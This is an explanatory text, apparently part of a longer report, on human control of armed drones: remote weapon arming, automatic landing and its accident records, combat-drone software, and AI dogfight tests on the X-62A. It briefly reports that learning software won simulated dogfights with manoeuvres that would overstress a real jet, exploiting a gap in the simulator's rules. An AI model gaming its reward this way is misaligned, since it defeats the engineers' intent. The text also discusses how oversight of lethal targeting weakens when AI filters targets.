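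The successor plan, the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), shows how human crews had earned the trust of troops on the ground. RPA stands for "remotely piloted aircraft". During an attack near friendly troops, the crew of a Predator or Reaper spoke by secure radio with a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist on the ground who directs air strikes. Many of the aircraft could also send live video to a receiver the controller carried. By 2014 controllers and crews had used the receivers in more than 1,000 weapons engagements. The controller could compare the video with what he saw and tell the crew if they were looking at the wrong building. Software that fired by itself would have to be able to exchange this information with the controller, or troops a few hundred metres from the target would have to accept an attack without that exchange.

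### The master arm switch

If the person who decides on weapons release is not on the aircraft, engineers have to connect her decision to the weapon. A fighter pilot has a master arm switch in the cockpit, and pressing the trigger does nothing while the switch is set to "safe". The pilot moves it to "arm" on the way to the target and back to "safe" afterwards. The pilot, the switch and the weapon are all in the same aircraft, so nothing outside it can interrupt the connection between them.

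The Office of the Secretary of Defense raised the problem of reproducing this switch in its 2005 roadmap. A crew must be able to arm a weapon remotely, and the weapon must return to a safe state if the link fails.

To arm a weapon, the operator uses a switch that sends a coded message, and the aircraft's computer checks that the message is genuine before enabling the firing circuit. A separate message releases the weapon, so a single false signal or operator error cannot both arm and release it. If either message fails to arrive, the weapon is not released.

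If the link fails between the two messages, the aircraft is carrying an armed weapon and the only person who could make it safe cannot reach it. One remedy is to make the armed state expire. For example, the control station might renew the arming message every second, and the aircraft would return the weapon to "safe" after missing three renewals. The aircraft would then fly its stored lost-link route, perhaps over friendly troops or a town, with the weapon disarmed. A short time limit lets brief interference disarm the weapon in the middle of an attack, while a long one leaves the aircraft armed without supervision.

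The choice is worse if the link fails after release. The Predator's Hellfire missile homes in on a laser spot that the aircraft holds on the target. While the link works, the crew can steer the missile away from an unexpected bystander by moving the spot. If the link fails while the missile is in the air, the aircraft can either hold the spot where it was, which completes an attack nobody can stop, or switch the laser off, after which nobody knows where the missile will land. Holding the spot is probably the better rule, since a person chose that target a few seconds earlier.

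Delay also weakens the operator's control. A radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary communications satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and back down. The picture makes this trip to reach the operator and her command makes it to reach the aircraft, so about half a second passes even if she reacts instantly and the equipment adds no delay. In practice she needs at least another second or so to react, and a running child covers several metres in that time.

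Making the weapon safe whenever the link fails protects bystanders, but it also lets an enemy disarm the aircraft with a jammer. U.S. Air Force planners recognized this problem in 2009. They wanted crewed aircraft to remain able to strike the most important targets, in case the links were unreliable or leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes". If a person must approve every shot, that person has to be in the aircraft when the radio does not work. The planners wanted to develop crewed and unmanned aircraft side by side, and thought some unmanned models might also have room for a pilot.

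Automating the flying makes it easier to keep a person's approval for weapons release. The planners allowed 16 megabits a second for each Predator or Reaper patrol, mostly because people on the ground wanted to watch the video. They described a planned military satellite network for mobile users that would typically carry 64 kilobits a second or less, which is at least 250 times slower. A half-megabyte still picture takes a quarter of a second to send at the higher rate and about a minute at 64 kilobits a second. If software flew the aircraft and searched the video, the operator could approve a shot over a link much too slow for flying by hand. A single picture might be enough to approve a shot at a parked rocket launcher in the desert, but it would work poorly for a moving target, and a picture a minute old would not show a minibus that had just arrived.

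### Full autonomy after 2025

In 2009, Air Force planners proposed that software first take over the dull parts of a mission, with a person in the loop. They expected this to cut the operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 percent. Common interfaces would then let companies add new functions without rebuilding the aircraft. Between 2015 and 2025, the planners wanted unmanned aircraft to share airspace with airliners worldwide and fly in formation with crewed aircraft. They put automatic target engagement in the last period, from 2025 to 2047, along with swarms and hypersonic flight.

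For 2025, the U.S. Air Force planned almost exactly the division of labour described at the start. Its planners imagined a medium-sized successor to the Predator and Reaper, available by 2020, that would take off and land automatically. Operators would direct it to its station without having to control it, and would then conduct the mission. This plan was much more cautious than the goals the Air Force had set itself in the 2001 roadmap.

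The planners did not expect the human decision to last, however. They expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". By 2047, they wrote, technology would shorten the cycle of observing, understanding, deciding and acting to millionths or billionths of a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve a shot.

The planners wanted leaders to decide, before the technology existed, whether machines should be allowed to make lethal decisions, in what circumstances and with what limits. They asked for the debate to start soon, so that policy would guide the technology instead of following it. They were especially worried about nuclear strike, which they thought might become technically feasible for unmanned aircraft before anyone had developed the safeguards. Their one lasting requirement was that people could override the machine, or change its level of autonomy, at any time. An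 override is of little use when the machine decides in a millionth of a second, and the planners did not resolve this conflict.

The speed argument matters more for some missions than others. A Reaper crew may follow a truck for six hours before attacking it, so saving ten seconds at the end gains nothing. An aircraft defending against missiles may have only seconds to respond. The planners put missile defence and combat against other aircraft among the last jobs their medium-sized aircraft would learn, so the missions with the best case for removing the person were also among the furthest off.

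In February 2014 the U.S. Air Force replaced the 2009 plan with *RPA Vector*, which looked ahead to 2038. Budgets were shrinking, and the planners said they were balancing the earlier vision against limited resources. The Air Force now defined its larger unmanned aircraft as remotely piloted aircraft, each of which required a qualified pilot. The planners wanted autonomous functions to reduce the workload of pilots and operators, and they expected qualified pilots to direct teams of several aircraft. Where different people controlled the aircraft and its sensors, the crew still had to know enough about the situation to act legally and safely.

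The term "remotely piloted" suggests a permanent role for a human pilot, but it doesn't specify whether the pilot decides on each weapons release. A pilot in charge of six aircraft could approve each shot, or could set all six to attack and watch. The planners also wanted "widespread use" of flexible autonomous systems because these would save time against an adversary, a milder form of the argument from 2009.

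In one respect, they hoped for more human control than ordinary bombs allowed. They were interested in small armed drones that a larger aircraft could drop and that would send back live video until impact. Unlike an ordinary bomb, such a drone could break off its attack after release, circle and try again.

Mica Endsley, the Air Force's chief scientist from 2013 to 2015, said there were "no plans" to remove humans from weapons release. She was describing intentions at the time, though people have quoted her statement as a commitment. The 2009 planners could also have said they had no such plans at the time, since they had put automatic engagement after 2025 and made it depend on decisions nobody had made. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, already in force, did not forbid them either, since senior officials could approve exceptions.

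Col. Brandon Baker was firmer when the Air Force published its plan for small drones in 2016, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that a human would still make the decisions on airstrikes. Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, said that having people physically fly Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future". He wanted to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop", with one pilot in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that mostly ran themselves.

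Baker used the "loop" phrases to describe how the aircraft would be flown, not how its weapons would be fired, so someone who read only the first half of his remarks could think he also wanted a human merely on the loop for attacks.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force expected small drones to become its main source of surveillance one day, and swarming was a "key element" of the plan. Some of the drones would also carry weapons, as "weapons mules" for crewed aircraft. This would solve part of the master arm problem, because a pilot flying nearby could fire the weapons over a short radio link, without satellite delay.

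Baker gave no date when humans would stop deciding on weapons release, and in that sense he treated their role as permanent. But he was only one colonel explaining a single plan, and the 2009 planners had spoken for the same service.

### Two rounds of questions

Few of these forecasts came from the people who flew and bought the aircraft. Alberto Sigala, an Air Force captain, set out to get their views in his 2019 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*. He pointed out that the services had published many roadmaps without explaining in practical terms how autonomy would fit into particular missions. Ten years after the 2009 plan, pilots still controlled most military unmanned aircraft remotely, and these aircraft had little autonomy.

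Sigala used the Delphi method, in which experts give their forecasts separately and anonymously. The organiser then shows them a summary of the answers and asks again. Anonymity lets the experts change their minds without losing face and prevents senior officers from silencing junior ones. Sigala ran two rounds, asking about the next 20 years, with a panel of people who operated, bought or researched the Air Force's unmanned aircraft.

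In the first round, the panelists named missions and the difficulties facing them, using a written guide to levels of autonomy so that everyone meant roughly the same thing by each level. In the second, they rated answers on fixed scales. Sigala discussed current missions under four headings: surveillance, strike, search and rescue, and relaying communications. Future missions had seven headings, including refuelling other aircraft, carrying cargo, electronic warfare and defence against ballistic missiles.

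He had the panel assign each mission a current and a future level of autonomy, instead of giving each aircraft one score. Several of the new missions involve no decision to kill, so an air force could greatly expand its use of autonomy without extending it to weapons release. Missile defence is the obvious exception, and it also leaves people the least time to decide.

The panelists sorted the obstacles into problems of technology, data, and programme management, and estimated how long each would take to solve. They added a fourth group, the difficulty of discussing autonomy. Operators, buyers and researchers will struggle to write a requirement for a level of autonomy if they cannot agree on what that level means. The Defense Science Board had complained about levels of autonomy seven years earlier, and Sigala's panelists evidently still had trouble with the terminology.

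This Delphi panel has two limits that a second round does not fix. The experts all worked on Air Force aircraft, so their agreement could reflect what their employer already believed. Their estimates are also better evidence of what will be technically possible than of what will be allowed. A researcher may have a good idea of when software will be able to distinguish a launcher from a tractor, but people outside the panel will decide whether to let it fire.

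### The promise in 2026

Senior officers still promise that humans will make the decision. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post he praised AI tools for cutting work that had taken hours, and sometimes days, to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The Air Force has kept to the principle even in air combat, where speed matters most. It stressed human oversight of weapon release when an uncrewed jet from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, built to fly alongside crewed fighters, fired a missile at a simulated target (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*).

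David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the principal planner of the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain" and AI that controls it. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The distinction is clear enough for a single truck on a screen, but it blurs as the number of targets grows. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, to do with 20 people work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If software sorts through thousands of possible targets and an officer approves the thirty it shows her, she has made the final decision on those thirty but has decided nothing about the targets it left out, and she may know little about why it chose these.

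## The expectation that a human would still handle takeoff and landing

Forecasters who wanted a person to approve every shot mostly expected software to do the flying. The services that operated unmanned aircraft in the 1990s and 2000s were more cautious. Software could hold a course for twenty hours, but in most units a trained pilot had to handle takeoff and landing. Few planners published a forecast that this would still be true in 2025, and the Air Force's 2009 plan projected automatic takeoff and landing by 2020. The assumption is easier to find in training courses and in budgets that had no money for automatic landing.

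### Why the runway looked hardest

An aircraft cruising at 5,000 metres can drift 20 metres from its planned height without harm, but an error of two metres just above a runway can break the landing gear. The pilot also has very little time to react, because an aircraft approaching at 90 knots on the usual three-degree slope sinks about 2.4 metres a second and touches down about 12 seconds after passing a height of 30 metres. If a gust drops a wing or the engine stops, the pilot has to notice, choose a response and carry it out before touchdown.

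Unmanned aircraft are often light, with long, thin wings that help them stay up for hours but also let gusts push them around easily. In 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that winds of up to 70 knots had kept most types on the ground for much of the time in Afghanistan and Iraq. Short runways also make landing harder. The Army's Hunter had to use a hook to catch a cable stretched across the runway, as planes do on a carrier. A ship's deck is shorter still and moves up and down with the sea, and Navy crews recovered the small Pioneer by flying it into a net.

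Other aircraft also gather around airfields. A pilot in a cockpit needs 10 to 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft and steer clear, and a remote pilot also has to wait for the radio link. Onboard software could react without that delay. However, in simulations, automatic avoidance manoeuvres for crewed aircraft sometimes made matters worse, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified them.

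### Pilots beside the runway

The simplest solution was to put a pilot where he could see the aircraft. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the FAA, describes how this worked for the Hunter and Pioneer. An "external pilot" stood next to the runway and flew the aircraft off the ground with a control box much like a model-aircraft hobbyist's. He then handed it to an "internal pilot" in a ground station, who set its height, heading and speed with knobs. The external pilot took it back for the landing.

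For a pilot watching from the ground, pushing the stick left turns the aircraft to his left when it is flying away from him, but to his right when it is flying towards him. An aircraft coming in to land is usually flying towards him, and it is too low to leave room for a mistake.

Designers looked for better controls. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) reviewed an experiment in which pilots steered by tilting a hand-held model, which the aircraft copied, or by speaking commands such as "go north". The model gave the fastest response, but only the spoken commands eliminated the reversal, and they were slower and less reliable.

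Air Force Predator pilots flew from indoors, using a stick, rudder pedals and a forward-looking camera with a view 30 degrees wide. They could not feel the aircraft move or hear its engine properly. The delay in the satellite link made it impractical to land the aircraft by hand from another continent, so a launch-and-recovery crew near the runway flew the takeoff and landing over a direct radio link. After takeoff, that crew passed the aircraft to a crew in the United States.

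External pilots needed a lot of training. According to the 2005 roadmap, a Hunter external pilot trained for 16 weeks and flew for 30 hours, and the Army trained only four a year. The Pioneer course took 17 weeks and 102 flying hours, about 80 of them with small radio-controlled models. Internal pilots took separate courses. The Army's Shadow needed no external pilot because it took off from a launcher and landed automatically. Its operators trained for 24 weeks but flew for only 14.5 hours, and the Army trained 240 a year.

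Every handover also gave the crews a chance to make a mistake. In one Hunter accident, a maintenance worker had switched off the autopilot and forgotten to switch it back on. The external pilot didn't use it, so he didn't notice. The internal pilot then took over, expecting the autopilot to hold the height, and the aircraft descended until it crashed. A Predator crew did the handover steps in the wrong order and turned off the engine and the stability system. If the Hunter had had both automatic takeoff and automatic landing, the internal pilot could have kept control throughout, without handovers to or from an external pilot.

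### The case against the pilot

Pentagon planners argued in 2005 that human pilots were the weak point. A pilot may repeat a mistake, and other pilots certainly may make it too, but engineers can correct software after an accident and update every aircraft. The planners expected this to bring losses from human error close to zero in the long run. Pilots may also be tempted to rescue a poor approach, whereas software makes the aircraft climb away and try again if it doesn't meet preset conditions.

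Landing by hand also takes practice, and practice flights lead to aircraft losses. The United States had lost 301 F-16 fighters by 2005, only six of them in combat. In their earlier roadmap, the planners had already sought to reduce operating costs by flying fewer practice sorties.

Air Education and Training Command's *Road to Wings Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020), a handbook of lessons from accidents, describes two Reaper crews who crashed their aircraft while practicing a landing without engine power. One aircraft hit the airfield's perimeter fence and the ground 900 feet short of the runway. The other flew into power lines while its crew was using a camera that gave almost no sense of height.

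A third Reaper pilot attempted his first landing at maximum weight in a crosswind, with the controls trimmed nose-down. The aircraft bounced, and he tried to correct each bounce with the stick, but each correction helped cause the next. On the seventh impact the nose gear failed and a main wheel leg sheared off. His crew had called for him to climb away, but he did not do so properly. The investigators also blamed the equipment and the hurry to get the Reaper into service. The Air Force had no simulator suitable for practising landings, and the aircraft had no altimeter that measured its height above the ground directly. Engineers have since fitted three laser altimeters, which give a precise height below 100 feet.

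In April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of procurement, complained that the Air Force had left automatic landing for the Predator out of its budget, and said he had ordered the service to move as fast as possible. *Young Slams AF Over UAV Dough* (2009), an article on Military.com, reported that the Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65. Human error accounted for 36 percent of the losses, and about 15 percent of all losses happened during landing.

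That is about ten aircraft. In Stars and Stripes' *Official*, an account of the same briefing, a defence official put landing at roughly half of the human-error cases, or about 12. Defense Daily quoted Young as saying that automatic landing could probably have prevented a sixth of the losses, or about 11. Young put the price of a Predator at $3 million to $4 million, so the landing losses came to between $30 million and $48 million over 15 years. Nobody had yet estimated the cost of fitting the fleet with automatic landing, so Young could not show that it would pay for itself.

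The Air Force had a reasonable excuse. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the Pentagon had told the service to get as much aerial surveillance to Iraq and Afghanistan as possible, and that it was keeping 35 patrols of Predators and Reapers in the air at once. The 2005 roadmap had already warned that the pace of operations left no time to withdraw systems for long upgrades.

The Army also used enlisted soldiers as drone pilots, while the Air Force used officers. In a paper for the Air Force's staff college, Rafnson argued that officers should keep piloting Air Force drones because the missions were riskier and more complicated. That may be a good reason to have an officer in charge of an armed aircraft over a town, but it does little to settle who should land it.

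### What the accident records support

Young contrasted the Air Force's losses with the Army's use of drones that landed themselves. The accident records support his argument less than he suggested. The table's accident counts come from Williams's 2004 review, and its rates come from the 2005 roadmap. The rates cover accidents that destroyed an aircraft or did serious damage.

| Aircraft | Who landed it | Accidents reviewed | Involving human error | Errors or failures in landing | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
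|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | External pilot | 239 | 28% | 46 pilot errors (19%) | 281 |
| Hunter | External pilot | 32 | 47% | 7 pilot errors (22%) | 47 |
| Predator | Pilot indoors, by camera | 12 | 67% | 1 pilot error (8%) | 20 |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 24 | 21% | 6 landing-system failures (25%) | 191 |

The share of accidents involving human error was less than half as large for the Shadow as for the Hunter. Automatic landing removed the pilot's landing errors, but failures of the automatic system figured in 25 percent of the Shadow's accidents, about the same share as pilots' landing errors in the Hunter's (22 percent).

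The Shadow also crashed far more often per hour than the Hunter or the Predator. It was small and cost $325,000, about a seventh of the Predator's price without sensors, so cheaper parts probably explain much of the difference. Better parts also seem to have made the Hunter safer. After three crashes within weeks in 1995, engineers reviewed its components and made the motors that move its control surfaces seven times more reliable. Its accident rate fell from 255 to 24 per 100,000 hours, while external pilots continued to land it by hand.

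The share of accidents blamed on people can also mislead, because it rises when engineers fix the machinery, even if the pilots are no worse than before. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist working with the Air Force, found such a shift in Predator accidents. Equipment was the main cause from 1997 to 2006, but people accounted for 83 percent of the more recent accidents. The overall accident rate was also rising, so better machinery cannot be the whole explanation. Lt. Col. Robert Herz, who studied the accidents for his doctorate, blamed the Air Force for sending pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required". If he was right, longer courses might have achieved some of what Young wanted from software.

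The best evidence for Young's view came later. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013), a thesis by an Air Force major, covered 149 Predator and Reaper accidents from 2006 to 2011, 88 of which involved human error. Of those 88, 37 happened during landing (24 of the Predator's 69 and 13 of the Reaper's 19). About a quarter of all the accidents therefore involved human error during landing, which takes a few minutes of a flight that can last a day. Taranto's sample is also fairer than Williams's, because crews flew both aircraft from the same type of ground station. But another 37 of the Predator's human-error accidents happened on the way to or from somewhere, and automatic landing would not have prevented those.

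Even so, hand-flown Reapers became much safer. In the 2017 financial year they had four accidents of the most serious class in a record 292,000 flight hours, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011*. That is about 1.4 per 100,000 hours, within the range of one to two that Taranto gave for Air Force fighters. The Air Force had raised the damage threshold for this class to $2 million in 2010, which makes the later figure look slightly better. Automatic landing played no part in the improvement, because an Air Force Reaper first landed itself in 2018.

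### How an aircraft lands itself

The software first needs the runway's position and direction. Under the Reaper's original procedure, the computer calculated these from reference points that the crew marked electronically as the aircraft taxied down the runway. The software then plans a circuit of the airfield and a straight final approach. On a three-degree slope, the aircraft should be about 97 metres up at one nautical mile from touchdown and 48 metres up at half that distance.

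The aircraft next needs an accurate position. Ordinary satellite navigation can be several metres out, which is too much near the ground. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot beside the runway can measure the error and radio a correction. The Shadow's system instead used a ground radar that tracked a device on the aircraft. Many times a second, the autopilot adjusts the control surfaces and throttle to correct any departure from the planned path. In a crosswind, it points the nose slightly into the wind to keep the aircraft's track on the centreline.

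At set heights the computer checks that speed, position and rate of descent are within limits. If any of them is not, it adds power, climbs and makes another approach.

In the last few metres the aircraft flares, raising its nose to soften the touchdown. One simple rule sets the rate of descent according to height. For example, the aircraft might sink at 0.5 metres a second, plus 0.3 metres a second for each metre of height. If it descends at 2.4 metres a second on the approach, the flare begins about six metres up, where the rule gives the same rate. The aircraft should be sinking at 1.4 metres a second at three metres and 0.5 at touchdown.

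The landing now depends on the altimeter. If it reads two metres too high, the aircraft hits the runway descending at 1.1 metres a second, twice as fast as intended. If it reads two metres too low, the aircraft levels off about 30 centimetres above the runway and floats, using up the length it needs to stop. Software follows the rule far more consistently than a pilot looking through a camera, but it acts on the altimeter reading even when that reading is wrong.

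After touchdown the computer cuts the power, applies the brakes and steers along the centreline. It must first detect correctly that the aircraft has landed. In November 2000 ground handling damaged the antennas of the Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, and its altimeter then read two feet while it was hovering at 500 feet. On the command to land, it descended two feet, and the software registered a landing and switched off the engine.

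In other accidents, too, the automation worked exactly as its designers had specified. The Global Hawk's planning software set a speed of 155 knots between any two points on a route that differed enough in height, and nobody had considered that both points might be on the ground. After one landing, the aircraft accelerated while taxiing between two such points, missed a turn and collapsed its nose gear. In another case, a Shadow crew sent a command to stop the engine of an aircraft that had just crashed. The aircraft's broken antenna could not receive the command, so the ground station held it, then sent it to a second Shadow when the crew took control of that aircraft on its approach.

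Pilots can step in only if they know what the aircraft is about to do, and Williams noted in his 2006 study that people who monitor automation become slower to notice its errors and to take over by hand. Automation also moves work to mission planners. According to an accident report from 2000, writing and checking a Global Hawk mission plan took three to five weeks.

### From the Condor to the Reaper

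By 1989, DARPA's Condor was flying entire flights automatically, including takeoff and landing. But a handful of test flights with one large aircraft showed only that this was possible in good conditions. The Shadow and the Global Hawk brought automatic landing into regular service only in the early 2000s, and both flew from prepared sites with plenty of planning.

Unmanned aircraft could land even on a carrier by July 2013, when the Navy's X-47B, a jet-powered test aircraft, made its first arrested landing on one (Carey, 2014). The X-47B worked out its position relative to the moving ship by comparing satellite signals received on board with those received on the carrier. It landed twice that day. On a later approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and flew to an airfield ashore instead.

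In the same year the Predator and Reaper, the Air Force's busiest unmanned aircraft, still depended on pilots using control sticks. An Air Force Reaper did not land automatically until 2018, Unmanned Systems Technology (2018) reported, nine years after Young's order and in the year the Predator retired. The maker, General Atomics, expected the automatic landing system to let the Reaper operate in stronger crosswinds. In January 2018 the company had announced that the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, took off, landed and taxied entirely under satellite control in a demonstration (*GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B*, 2018).

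The Air Force's own operational test pilots followed with an automatic takeoff and landing in February 2021. The pilot activates a planned profile and monitors it, as Rio Rosado (2021) explained in *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*. An aircraft still had to taxi down a runway before it could land there automatically. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021) describes how a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada avoided this requirement in July 2021. For a landing at Cannon, in New Mexico, they marked the reference points on imagery. For Holloman, in the same state, they surveyed the runway with the Reaper's targeting camera as it approached. The test used pilots and sensor operators who had never taken off or landed a Reaper.

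A local unit at Holloman kept a direct radio link ready during the test in case of emergency, Sanchez wrote in *Untethered MQ-9 from Creech lands at Holloman*.

By 2025 makers were designing combat jets that would not normally be landed by hand. FlightGlobal (2026) reported that the two prototypes in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying that year, and that one set of software flies the aircraft while another handles combat tasks. Anduril said that even on its aircraft's first flight no operator used a stick and throttle, and that the aircraft returned to land at the push of a button while a person watched.

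### Who still landed aircraft in 2025

The Reaper was the main large American unmanned aircraft that people still sometimes landed by hand. Automatic landing was available, but units adopted it gradually. In 2023 all students at the main Reaper school qualified on it in a simulator, but most needed more training at their squadrons before using it in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. That September, a launch-and-recovery crew in Africa still launched a Reaper for a crew in Ohio, according to *New Report* (2024), the magazine's account of the crash that followed.

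Pilots were also still needed for emergencies. In August 2025 a Reaper over the Middle East lost its engine, probably because of a damaged wire in the fuel system. Its pilot, in South Dakota, guided it for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing that buckled the landing gear, Task & Purpose reported. American forces then destroyed it on the ground. An aircraft without power has only one chance to land, wherever it can reach, so the software cannot abort the landing and climb away. The two Reaper crews in the handbook had crashed while practising this kind of landing.

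The most numerous hand-flown aircraft were small attack drones, which Ukrainian and Russian soldiers steered through video goggles from launch to impact. These drones do not land, so nobody had a reason to automate landing.

For the Reaper, the larger gain from automation was that it could operate from more places. A deployment used to require about 55 maintainers, plus ground stations, antennas and other equipment at the airfield. In the 2023 exercise, ten maintainers and a pallet and a half of gear supported two Reapers at a base in North Dakota, a load that fits in one transport aircraft. The Air Force wants to spread its aircraft among small airfields so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at one base, and it could hardly do that if each airfield needed 55 people and a ground station. However, the new arrangement relies on the satellite link during takeoff and landing, when the aircraft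 has the least room for trouble, instead of a short direct radio link that was probably harder to jam.

Automating takeoff and landing removed the second crew at the runway, but the crew flying the aircraft remained because the Air Force still required people to watch every automatic takeoff and landing for safety. Whether one person could then look after several aircraft depends more on what the aircraft do between takeoff and landing.

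## What large uncrewed combat aircraft do on their own, and who fires

In its 2005 roadmap, the U.S. Department of Defense ranked missions that involve weapons by complexity, with electronic warfare lowest, attacks on ground targets above it and air combat at the top. Its planners expected air combat to be among the hardest jobs to automate. All of these missions require many decisions in a short time, so the planners thought progress would depend on more autonomy.

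### A date for air combat

Air & Space Forces Magazine read the roadmap's chart as showing that unmanned aircraft would begin suppressing enemy air defences between 2005 and 2010, and would begin air combat between 2020 and 2025, replacing the F-15 and F-16. Between 2025 and 2030, one kind of aircraft would do both jobs and strike ground targets, replacing the F-22, then the newest American fighter. The magazine's short item *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* called the air combat date a surprise, since most people had expected it to come much later.

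How badly the forecast failed depends partly on whether it predicted that unmanned aircraft would replace crewed fighters or supplement them. The magazine wrote of replacing the F-15 and F-16, but the planners' own text said unmanned aircraft "may eventually supplement manned aircraft" in these roles. Nobody has replaced a fighter fleet with uncrewed aircraft, though the Air Force now wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to supplement crewed fighters.

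The planners do not seem to have thought that air combat required a machine as capable as a fighter pilot. They expected their human-equivalent computer to be ready for aircraft only between 2025 and 2030, after the first air combat missions were due. They also imagined operations like the 1990s no-fly zones over Bosnia and Iraq, with most of the crews and staff staying in the United States. People could do some of that work by remote control, and had already tried. In December 2002 a Predator fired an air-to-air missile at an Iraqi MiG-25, which shot the Predator down, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* recounts. A crew on the ground was flying the Predator, so the fight involved hardly any autonomy.

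The chart gave the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme as its example for the strike missions and listed no programme for air combat. The Pentagon ended the joint programme in 2006, within a year of publishing the schedule. The Navy's share of the work led to the X-47B, which landed on a carrier but never fired a weapon.

At the end of 2025, the United States had no uncrewed fighter in service. Its two CCA prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, had been flying for a few months and had not fired any weapons. Their makers, General Atomics and Anduril, won production contracts in June 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The service wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, and ExecutiveGov (2026) reported an intermediate goal of 500 by 2032.

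If that plan holds, uncrewed jets will join the fighter force in numbers five to ten years after the start of the planners' window. Most of the money is still for development. For the 2027 financial year, the Air Force requested $1.37 billion for CCA research and $996.5 million to buy aircraft, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026).

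### Software in layers

A CCA uses separate software for flying and for fighting. Suppose a pilot in an F-22 tells one to guard a patch of sky 40 kilometres to the north. The mission software turns the order into a plan with a route, a height, a direction to point the sensors and a rule for when to turn towards an intruder. It then sends the flight software a stream of requests for a heading, a speed or a climb. The flight software, which doesn't need the plan itself, moves the control surfaces and sets the engine to meet each request without stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

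FlightGlobal reported in February 2026 that the mission software's first tasks would be to use air-to-air weapons and to communicate with crewed aircraft, taking orders from their pilots and sending back sensor data. Mission programs from two companies flew that month, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick on the YFQ-42A on 12 February and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A on 24 February.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, is a set of government-owned common interfaces between the aircraft and these programs, meant to let different companies' mission software run on the same aircraft. If General Atomics had invented its own interface, only that company could easily have changed what its jet did in combat. Collins and Shield AI both told FlightGlobal that their software could work on either jet. The test flights provided better evidence than these assurances, because crews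 passed control of an aircraft from one software pilot to another in the air, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026).

The Air Force also buys the software separately, so an update could change how much a CCA does by itself without changing the airframe. Six companies may compete, and three (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) received money for the first of two six-month contests. The service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the jets, and will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful to the people who fight with it.

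Engineers can also put a safety filter between the software that gives commands and the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one tested on the X-62A, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified so that experimental software could fly it. The filter uses a mathematical tool called a control barrier function. To enforce a minimum height, for example, it could limit the aircraft's descent to 0.1 × *h* metres per second, where *h* is the aircraft's height in metres above that minimum. The aircraft could then descend at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres above the minimum, at up to 20 when it is 200 metres above, and not at all once it reaches the minimum. The filter leaves a command unchanged if it meets this limit and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. On a real jet, the calculation has to predict further ahead, because a heavy aircraft cannot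 stop descending instantly.

In September 2024 the filter passed all 14 of its test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. That is encouraging, but software that failed one test in five would still pass 14 in a row about 4 percent of the time. A human was flying, so the tests did not cover an AI pilot. The method also works only for limits that someone can write as a formula, such as a minimum height or a maximum load on the wings. A rule against shooting at airliners cannot be written that way unless the aircraft has already identified which radar contact is the airliner.

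### Dogfights in the X-62A

The best-known tests of AI in air combat used the same aircraft, the X-62A. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School had machine-learning software fly it in mock dogfights (close-range combat within visual range) against F-16s with human pilots.

The software had learned by trial and error. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, it fought billions of simulated engagements and received a numerical score, called a reward, for doing the right thing. It consistently beat human pilots in the simulator. But the simulator had no rules against overstressing the airframe, so software could win with manoeuvres that might have broken a real jet. The engineers added such rules before the flight tests.

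Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, then attacks, including nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that figure is their closing speed, they were a little over a second apart. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off at any moment but never needed to during the dogfights.

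Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, would not tell reporters who won, because the results were classified. The public therefore does not know whether the software was a better fighter pilot than the humans outside the simulator. It did fly a fighter safely at close quarters with another one, which surprised people who thought machine learning too unpredictable for flight controls. This happened within the planners' 2020–25 window.

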